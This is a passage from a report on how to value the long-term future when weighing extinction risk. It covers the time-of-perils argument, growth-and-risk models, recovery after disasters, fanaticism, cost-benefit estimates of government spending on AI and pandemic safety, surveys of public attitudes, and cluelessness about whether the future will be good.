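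Most people who think both that the present is very dangerous and that the future is immensely valuable therefore believe in a time of perils. On this view, risk is high now because technology has made humanity powerful, but it will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. (Clancy uses the phrase more narrowly, for a period of biological risk.)

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds such a period to the Simple Model. Suppose it lasts N centuries with a risk r in each, and let V_safe be the value of the future once the risk has fallen. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

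fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

where v is the value of one century. The first part is the gain within the perilous period, which is always less than one century. The second part is where a very large value could come from. It multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century, fr, by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

The table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in centuries of present welfare, if the risk during the perilous period is 20% per century.

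| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for the case of two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%. His formula and his own table both give 16.)

The gain is large only if the danger is brief and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

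Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect risk to fall quickly. One is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought people had gained power without gaining wisdom, and Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad doubts these changes could be large enough. A united world would care about all of humanity, not only the citizens of one country. That would make preventing extinction twenty times as important for a country with 5% of the world's population, but less than seven times as important for India and China, which each have more than 15%.

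Economic growth might also make people safer. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer, but they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. If society allocates its resources optimally, risk may rise for a time and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that consumption causes the risk in this model, whereas most people who worry about extinction worry about new technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Countries may also spend too little on safety, because each would like the others to pay.

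The third hope is space settlement. Colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord thinks such natural threats make up only a tiny share of the total risk. A settlement on Mars would probably offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence. Colonies many light years apart might be much safer, but founding them would take millennia.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing every risk. This is a large gap, since AI is also one of the main reasons to think the risk is high now.

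Thorstad's objections succeed against anyone who assumes that risk will fall, but they are weaker against someone who thinks there is a small chance that it will. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk of extinction in each, and that the risk afterwards is one in a million per century. That possibility alone is worth about 640,000 W, seven times Clancy's highest break-even. To bring the value of the future below Clancy's break-evens, a critic has to show that a large and lasting fall in risk is very unlikely. Thorstad argues only that nobody has given a good reason to expect one.

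### How growth and risk interact

The value of a safer future also depends on what people do with it. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán compares twenty combinations of risk and growth. The table gives twelve of his results for an action that cuts extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is roughly W, a year of world welfare at its present level.

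| Path of extinction risk | No growth in value | Cubic growth | Rapid growth up to a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One time of perils | 0.0089 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradually falling | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

Cubic growth means value rises with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a constant speed.

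With constant risk and no growth, the action is worth about four hours of present world welfare. Assuming a time of perils raises this to about three days, and assuming cubic growth instead raises it to about four months. With both assumptions, it is worth 54,600 years. Each assumption adds far less alone because growth takes a long time to build up, and a longer future adds little if every year is no better than the present one.

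A second perilous period later on lowers the results by just under a fifth, which is surprisingly little. If risk falls gradually, the results are barely higher than if it stays constant, although Muñoz Morán warns that the figures for a gradual fall are sensitive to the settings and the length of time modelled.

### Whether the effects last

The results also depend on how long the reduction in risk lasts. Most are about ten times larger if it lasts fifty years instead of five. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions will reduce the risk for more than fifty years. A later government may repeal a law, and new technology may make a precaution useless. Someone else might have taken the same precaution a few years later, in which case acting now only brings it forward.

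Christian Tarsney raises a more general challenge, which is that an action today can affect the world in a million years only if nothing cancels its effect in the meantime. Suppose humanity will begin settling the stars in a thousand years. If the yearly chance of a cancelling event is 0.1%, the effect of today's action has a 37% chance of surviving until then. At 1% a year, the chance is about one in 23,000, which discounts the benefits of space settlement almost entirely.

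Preventing extinction may do better on this test than most attempts to influence the far future, because extinction is permanent, while a reform can fade within a generation. Another intelligent species might eventually evolve and take humanity's place, however. The benefit of preventing extinction this century would be lost mainly if humanity went extinct later. For extinction, Tarsney's challenge is therefore largely the same as the question of whether humanity is in a time of perils.

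### Whether survivors would recover

Parfit's comparison depends on the survivors of the first war eventually rebuilding. If they never do, the war destroys much of the future too, and extinction is no longer so different from other catastrophes. Alexandrie and Eden test this using standard economic models of how many children people have.

Governments may already divide their spending on disaster prevention so that an extra dollar would do equal good for people now alive, whichever disaster it went towards. If so, a donor who cares about all generations should compare what share of the future each disaster would destroy for every 1% of the present population it killed. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later lives, so its ratio is 1. The ratio is close to zero for a smaller disaster from which humanity fully recovers.

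Whether humanity recovers from a disaster depends on birth rates. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more land each, so they can support more children, and the population grows back. But if social norms determine family size, a disaster that halves the population leaves it half as large indefinitely, and the ratio is 1. On that assumption, Parfit had the comparison backwards, because a war that kills 99% of people also removes 99% of future lives, and killing the last 1% removes only the remaining 1%.

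The answer is more complicated in the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern birth rates. When many workers die, wages rise because each survivor has more machines and land to work with. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but parents also give up more pay for the time they spend raising them. With Alexandrie and Eden's settings, the population partly recovers from a disaster that kills fewer than about 13% of people. After a larger disaster it shrinks further, and the ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35%.

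If a war destroys people and capital in equal proportion, wages in this model stay the same. People then have as many children as they would have had anyway, so the population loss is permanent. Likewise, saving a life permanently raises the population if enough capital is added to keep wages from falling. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 on mosquito nets to save one life and $40,000 on the extra capital. Assuming 10^24 future lives, every $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion of them, roughly a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for spending on biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, because it assumes the model holds forever.

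The calculation also assumes that there could be 10^24 people or more and that birth rates would keep the population wherever the last disaster left it, but these assumptions are hard to reconcile. Futures that large are mostly ones in which humanity expands until it fills the space available, and in those futures the survivors of a catastrophe should eventually expand too. Parfit was therefore probably right to assume recovery in the largest futures. In a smaller future on Earth, however, a disaster that killed half the population could have permanent effects, and an analyst who counted only the risk of extinction might miss a large part of the loss.

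### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Many people feel it is a mistake to let a one-in-a-trillion chance settle a decision. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that any probability, however small, can matter more than a certainty if the possible outcome is good enough. On this view, a charity should stop saving lives today to pursue a barely possible future, provided that future would be good enough. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case may depend on multiplying very small probabilities by what is at stake, as is ordinarily done with larger ones.

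The obvious remedy, ignoring probabilities below some threshold such as one in a million, can miss a large combined risk. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each plan an experiment with a one-in-two-million chance of destroying the world. Each laboratory could ignore its own risk, yet together they would create a 0.5% chance of extinction. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on whether people count it as one large risk or many small ones, which should make no difference.

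Avoiding fanaticism without a threshold is difficult too. A 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving a thousand for certain. It also seems worth swapping that chance for one that is 1% smaller in relative terms but would save a thousand times as many lives. After 2,300 such swaps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in ten billion.

A person can avoid ending up there by refusing one of the swaps, but that means giving up a thousandfold gain because of a 1% drop in the odds. They could instead prefer each option to the one before it but not prefer the last to the first. They could also cap the value any future can have, but once a future reaches the cap, it no longer matters whether billions more people live good lives.

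A more practical difficulty is that tiny probabilities can appear on both sides of a decision. Kent concedes that a collider experiment might lead to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and that the chance of this is not necessarily small compared with 10^-15. Anyone who takes a 10^-22 chance of disaster seriously should give equal weight to a 10^-22 chance of rescue. Nobody can estimate either chance, so comparing them gives little guidance about whether to run the experiment.

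But Clancy's decision about science doesn't require probabilities nearly that small. A 7.3% chance that humanity lasts a million years on Earth, with 10 billion people living about as well as people do now, is enough to make the future worth 91,000 W. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity's chance of surviving twelve centuries is below 7.3%, so the danger would have to pass sooner.

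## Counting only what people alive now would lose

If humanity went extinct this decade, about 8 billion people would die. E[V*] is hard to estimate because of everyone who would have lived after them. Some economists and philosophers therefore leave out later generations and ask what governments should spend to protect people alive now, using the same methods as for road safety and air pollution. If the answer is much more than governments spend today, the case for spending more doesn't depend on whether humanity would have lasted a thousand years or a billion.

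### What a small cut in risk is worth to Americans

Shulman and Thornley make this case for the United States in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's probabilities for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI disaster, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe in the century, or 1.85% per decade. If a catastrophe killed at least 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people, any given person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. An American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying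 in a car crash.

They use the value of a statistical life to put a price on reducing that risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

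Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, saving 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, as if all the benefits arrived at the end of the decade, reduces this to $646 billion.

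The table shows how the result changes with less cautious assumptions.

| Cut in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, counting only Americans alive today | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

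Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate. With their other cautious assumptions, the package pays for itself if it cuts the risk by 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the decade's total risk. Their claim that it would do so is a guess. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know of our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Imagining these worlds makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

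The case for the pandemic measures is much stronger because it can rest on Covid-19 alone. That pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, by one estimate. If pandemics of that size happen about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, over nine-tenths of the itemised total, so most of the package may be worth buying even if nobody can forecast an unprecedented disaster.

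The argument can also hold with lower forecasts of risk. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to superforecasters' estimates from the large tournament that Clancy used. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 3.85%. Cutting that risk by a hundredth of its level would be worth up to $44 billion to the United States, assuming a value of $7 million per statistical life and a 3% discount rate.

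### Jones's spending model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gets much larger sums for AI alone. In an earlier paper, he asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth from AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer.

In Jones's basic calculation, a statistical life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but people would pay it once to protect the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP. Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though he concedes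 there is little sign this was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk. Real spending would probably remove only part of it, so Jones builds a model in which people spend an amount x on safety for T years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The probability that it happens is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. He sets α by choosing ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. Each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. People should therefore keep spending until the consumption they give up with the last dollar is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. When spending is small, the best share of GDP to spend each year is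 approximately

s ≈ φδ₀v − 1/(ξT)

where v is the value of a person's remaining life once the T years are over, measured in years of consumption. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, T is ten years and v is about 120. The first term is then 0.6, meaning that removing the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP. Subtracting 0.2 for the limited effect of spending leaves 40%, which is too large for the approximation to be accurate. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how this changes when one assumption changes at a time.

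| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

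Very effective spending lowers the best amount because people need less of it.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. Spending nothing is best when ξT × φδ₀v is less than 1. The product is 3 in the baseline case, so if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best spending would be zero.

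In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, while subject experts put it at 1.1%. The experts' figure is close to Jones's baseline, and the superforecasters' figure is low enough that optimal spending in his model would be zero. So even when the distant future is left out, the amount worth spending depends on which group of forecasters is right, as do most of Clancy's results.

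### How much safety money can buy

Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of American GDP a year. The baseline figure in Jones's model is more than a hundred times higher, although both calculations start from a risk of death of about 1% and similar values of a statistical life. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what money can buy. Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of particular measures, while Jones assumes that trillions of dollars a year would keep reducing the risk, without specifying how the money would be spent.

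How much safety spending is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk, and Jones's own assumptions about that differ widely. His rough calculation first supposes that spending 1% more on safety cuts the risk by 0.01% of its level, which would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP. In his full model's baseline case, the same increase cuts the risk by about 0.28% of its level. No data determine which is closer to the truth. Jones says he can't give the exact right number, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school.

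In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questions its comparison with Covid-19, where both the deaths and the cost of preventing them were clear. (The 2023 date on his slides must be a mistake because they discuss the 2025 paper.) He doubts that safety spending is separate from AI development, since most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how companies develop it. Making AI safer may then slow progress, an effect Jones's model doesn't include. As a benchmark, Lashkari notes that the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on climate change, a threat with more predictable trends.

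Lashkari also questions the expert surveys behind the risk estimates, because respondents may be overconfident or react to the wording of a question. People may learn more about the danger as AI develops, so it may be wrong to set the budget once, in advance. But some people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones and would plan for the worst plausible estimate, which would usually favour spending more.

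He also raises a question that affects both calculations, since an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. He mentions mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power as possible examples. Ord's 10% for AI also includes catastrophes that most people survive. Shulman and Thornley treat the whole 10% as a chance that at least 5 billion people die, so they may overstate the deaths from AI. They also leave out smaller disasters, which lowers their estimate.

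*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a still larger figure. In one set of its scenarios, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction. But the planner is paying for an indefinitely long and prosperous future, so we can learn little from the figure about what people alive now should pay for their own safety.

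### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on the claim that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, though they don't deny that those generations matter. They say this argument "overshoots", because it justifies extreme sacrifices as well as sensible precautions. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of future lives, for example, even a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk of extinction would count for more than saving everyone now alive.

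A government that acted on such figures might pay researchers to abandon technologies that pose even a tiny risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund sealed underground colonies whose residents never leave. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would soon lose the support of most citizens, so no democracy could sustain the policy. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it is based on what citizens would pay for their own safety.

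They also argue that a far more demanding policy would reduce existential risk only slightly further. The best ways of preventing extinction also protect people alive today, so a government that cared only about living citizens would already fund them, leaving less risk for further measures to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but adding the other would cut it only to 0.25%.

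Jones's results follow the same pattern. Giving future generations some weight raises spending by 13.7% of GDP a year but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%, partly because he assumes that no amount of money can bring it below 0.5%. Neither calculation rules out an expensive measure that would do little for the living but greatly reduce the chance of extinction.

Counting only what people alive now would lose may not justify building refuges. A well-stocked bunker would save very few of them, but its occupants might rebuild civilisation after a disaster. Shulman and Thornley would let governments fund refuges out of what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on disabled access, it similarly considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an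 average of $5 a year each for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

The $5 is only an illustration, but any such payment implies a value for the future. Suppose ten years of this spending would cut the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and citizens would be unwilling to pay more. They would then value the future at $165 trillion, or about six years of American GDP. The calculation therefore still includes the missing λ, but voters now choose it.

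Ord disagrees that concern for the long-term future leads to extreme policies. He says many moral views treat it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and some of them don't depend on how many people might live later. Someone might feel bound by a partnership between generations, an idea he takes from Edmund Burke, and not want their own generation to break a chain of 10,000 generations. Even someone who thinks people matter equally whenever they live can limit what a government may force its citizens to give up. Ord's own proposal is modest. He estimates that the world spends less than a thousandth of one percent of its income on existential risk, and would multiply this by at least 100, with 1% as a possible long-term target.

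Ord is right that these views needn't lead to extreme sacrifices. But a government can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars has to remove to be worth spending. Someone who believes breaking the chain of generations would be terrible still has to decide whether removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it is worth closing a hospital.

### How people judge extinction

How much voters care about the future is partly an empirical question. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied it using a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Participants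 who chose the difference between the second and third were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, while extinction would leave none. In the last, the future would be very long and free of war, crime and sadness unless everyone died. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

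| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The two public samples had 1,251 and 855 participants, the student sample had 196, and the last group had only 71. For Americans, the result for sterility did not clearly differ from the original.

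Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences unless someone mentions them. This is plausible, but reminding participants of those consequences came close to telling them what to think, and half the British sample and most of the Americans still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. Promising an excellent future had a much larger effect. Many people apparently care about later generations, but how much they care depends on how good they expect the future to be.

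Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American in a sample of 185 wanted 11% of the world's income to go towards reducing extinction risk and thought the current share was 2%. The 11% is higher than the 8.1% average in Jones's simulations and eleven times Ord's long-term target. Taken literally, it suggests that voters would accept much larger sacrifices than Shulman and Thornley suppose.

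In one sample of Americans, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. That probably shouldn't be taken literally, since the question didn't mention anything else the money could pay for. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Coleman and colleagues also asked people how likely they thought extinction was this century and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. The median American answers were 5% and 30%, while a sample of 143 people in China gave 15% and 40%. The researchers then ran two experiments to try to change Americans' priorities.

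In the first experiment, which had 1,000 participants, half began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median probability they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues than the control group did. In the second experiment, with 568 participants, half spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by outcomes. Their priorities didn't change either, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the control group.

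The two control groups, which had no such preparation, leaned in opposite directions. On a scale from −3 (favoring other issues) to +3 (favoring preventing extinction), the first averaged about +0.5 and the second about −0.7. A government that tried to include citizens' concern for the future in its calculations might therefore get a different answer from each survey.

### When the living have too little at stake

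Leaving out everyone not yet born is equivalent to giving the future a low value. If people alive now have about 40 years left on average, they would lose roughly 40 W from immediate extinction at today's level of welfare. With p at 0.98, about 28 W of this falls within the forecastable period and only 12 W beyond it. The imaginary policy with forecast benefits of 1 W and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction would then have an expected loss of 0.004 W, so its benefits would be 250 times the expected loss.

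Faster science looks good too, because even 40 W is less than half of Clancy's lowest break-even multiple of 95. But the comparison is unfair, because his estimate of the benefits of science includes benefits to people who haven't been born yet. An analyst who leaves those people out of the losses should also leave them out of the benefits, which would lower the break-even multiples by an amount that depends on how soon the benefits arrive.

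The interests of people alive now are often enough to justify spending on safety. If the benefits to them alone justify a measure's cost, counting future generations can only strengthen the case, provided their lives would be good. Otherwise, the value of the future matters again. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, this is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for several countries that share the cost. If it cost a hundred times as much, the benefits to people alive now would probably not justify it even for those countries together, whether humanity had a century left or a billion years.

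Jones's simulations suggest that such cases are common. When only the living count, the best spending is zero in 33% of the simulations. He then adds a future population as large as the present one and values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. In the report's terms, this adds at most about 80 W, which is still below Clancy's lowest break-even. Yet the share of simulations in which the best spending is zero falls to 15%, so this small allowance for the future justifies some spending in over half of the cases where the stakes for the living alone did not.

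This approach places almost no value on preventing some threats to humanity. One is a disaster in the year 2200, which would kill almost nobody alive today. Another is a disease that made everyone sterile but was otherwise harmless. People would lose the chance to have children and would grow old with nobody to care for them, but the value of a statistical life measures only what they would pay to avoid dying.

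That value comes from choices about ordinary risks, such as dangerous jobs, where one person may die but everyone else carries on. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, may accept that it is. But anyone who thinks universal sterility would be a disaster, even if everyone alive were happy to be childless, must give the future some value of its own.

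## Declining to give the future a single value

Someone can believe that the future matters a great deal and still refuse to put a number on its value. They may not know whether it will be good or bad, or they may think the evidence is too poor to say how likely each possibility is. They may also think that lost welfare isn't what makes extinction wrong. These views all go further than Clancy's, since Clancy declines to calculate λ but still treats it as an ordinary unknown number.

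### Effects that nobody can foresee

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of their journeys, and those of the strangers they hold up. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which sperm fertilises the egg. The good deed therefore changes who is born, and everything those people and their descendants go on to do.

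Such effects don't fade away or cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, reaching about 800 units after a million effects. So nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

Greaves thinks this is no reason to walk past the old lady. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. Greaves gives the two the same probability, so they cancel in the expected value and leave only the effects people can foresee. The philosopher James Lenman rejects this kind of reasoning, and it can produce contradictions. If a book of unknown colour is about to come off a shelf, the chance that it is red could be a half (if the options are red and not red) or a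 tenth (if the options are ten colours). Greaves concedes that no fully general rule is safe, but she thinks equal chances are plainly right for the old lady, as they are for a coin that nobody has examined.

She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. This arises when there are real reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be good, real reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, mosquito nets save children's lives, which may increase the population, or may reduce it if parents have fewer children once they expect them to survive. A larger population may damage the environment, but it may also produce more inventions. These arguments are not mirror images of each other, so there is no reason to assume they balance. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and argues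 that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.)

This is a problem for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can ignore the unforecastable future only if a policy's unknown effects average out to zero. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares malaria nets with a charity that spends about $7,500 to grant a seriously ill child's wish. About $4,500 spent on nets saves a child's life, so the nets seem far better. But nobody knows whether they raise or lower the chance of human extinction. If the future is vast, even a change in that chance of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the lives saved. Mogensen concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets.

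If we know that a policy makes extinction more likely, the remaining doubt is whether it would be good for humanity to survive.

### Whether the future will be good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (Kruus, 2025) argues that people may have no idea whether the distant future will contain more good than bad. Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts were close to chance after five years, and population and climate projections rarely go beyond 130 years. Yet estimates of the value of the future often assume that life will stay good on average for 100 million years or more. In the strong version of Kruus's view, people should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. Their values then cancel, so λ is zero and extinction is bad mainly for the people alive when it happens.

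The case for expecting a bad future is mostly about suffering. Kruus notes that many researchers think wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and that natural selection may favour some kinds of unpleasant experience. Future digital minds could also suffer, perhaps in enormous numbers. Settling space would make this worse if people took farms and wild ecosystems with them, or filled other planets with computers running miserable minds. The 10^36 lives that a galaxy could support might all be terrible.

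Sentient vertebrates may outnumber humans by between 1,000 and 100,000 to one, according to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a Giblin Lecture given at the University of Tasmania by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister. Even at 1,000 to one, the animals' suffering would cancel out all human welfare if each animal's life were a thousandth as bad as the average human life is good. But most of these animals are wild and would go on suffering if humans died out, whereas nobody would be left to breed farmed animals. Leigh cites the philosopher Gary O'Brien, who suggests that human survival could be good for wild animals because future people may learn to reduce their suffering.

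Optimists can point out that people live longer than they used to, have better food and housing, and lose far fewer children to disease. Peter Singer argues that moral concern has widened from the tribe to all of humanity. People also generally try to make their lives better, which may push the future in a good direction even after particular trends end. And few human lives seem so bad that the person would have been better off never existing. Kruus accepts that this case is plausible at first sight, but doubts that it tells us much about digital minds or people living millions of years from now.

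His conclusion that λ is zero is still hard to defend. He pairs every utopia with an equally plausible dystopia, as Greaves pairs stories about the old lady. But the evidence from human health differs in kind from the evidence from animal suffering, so his case looks much more like complex cluelessness, where Greaves denies that the chances must be equal.

λ can also be large if the future is only slightly more likely to be good than bad. If the future will be worth either 1,000,000 W or −1,000,000 W, a 50.5% chance that it is good makes λ 10,000. A 55% chance makes it 100,000, above all of Clancy's break-evens. If the future is smaller, reaching the same λ takes more confidence that it will be good. Kruus calculates that, on most of the pandemic risk estimates he uses, someone who is only 50.1% sure that the future will be good should expect a $250 billion programme against pandemics to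 save years of life more cheaply than the best health charities. However, his figures omit that the programme would remove only 1% of the risk. Including this in his model raises the required confidence to about 81%.

Even a fairly confident optimist can have a negative λ. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the future is worth 1,000,000 W and a 40% chance that it is bad. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, λ is 200,000. If it is twice as bad, λ is −200,000. Nobody has evidence to show which of these is closer to the truth.

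Greaves and MacAskill reply that the far future would matter even if λ were negative, because people could still try to improve it, for instance by preventing advanced AI from locking in a bad society. That is a reason to care about what happens in the future, but it doesn't count against a policy that makes extinction more likely.

### When the probabilities are imprecise

The 60% in that example was invented. Mogensen thinks that when evidence is this poor, people shouldn't settle on a single probability. He represents their beliefs with a set of probability functions, each of which fits the evidence. Someone might then say that the chance of a good future is anywhere from 40% to 80%, without treating any figure in that range as more likely than another. Each function gives its own expected value for the future, so λ becomes a range. That range can't be averaged into a single value because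 the functions have no weights.

People often treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are black. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, although both make sense for someone who prefers known odds.

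Greaves allows that imprecise probabilities may be a mistake, and that a rational person may have to settle on precise ones and maximise expected value. Mogensen admits that his case for such wide ranges of probabilities rests largely on intuition. But anyone who accepts imprecise probabilities needs a new rule for making decisions.

Consider again the imaginary policy with forecast benefits of 1 W and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing extinction. Suppose λ could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000,000. The table adds the policy's benefits to the expected value of the future beyond the forecast.

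| λ | Value if the government refuses | Value if it goes ahead | Gain from going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | −1,000 W | −998.9 W | 1.1 W |
| 0 | 0 W | 1 W | 1 W |
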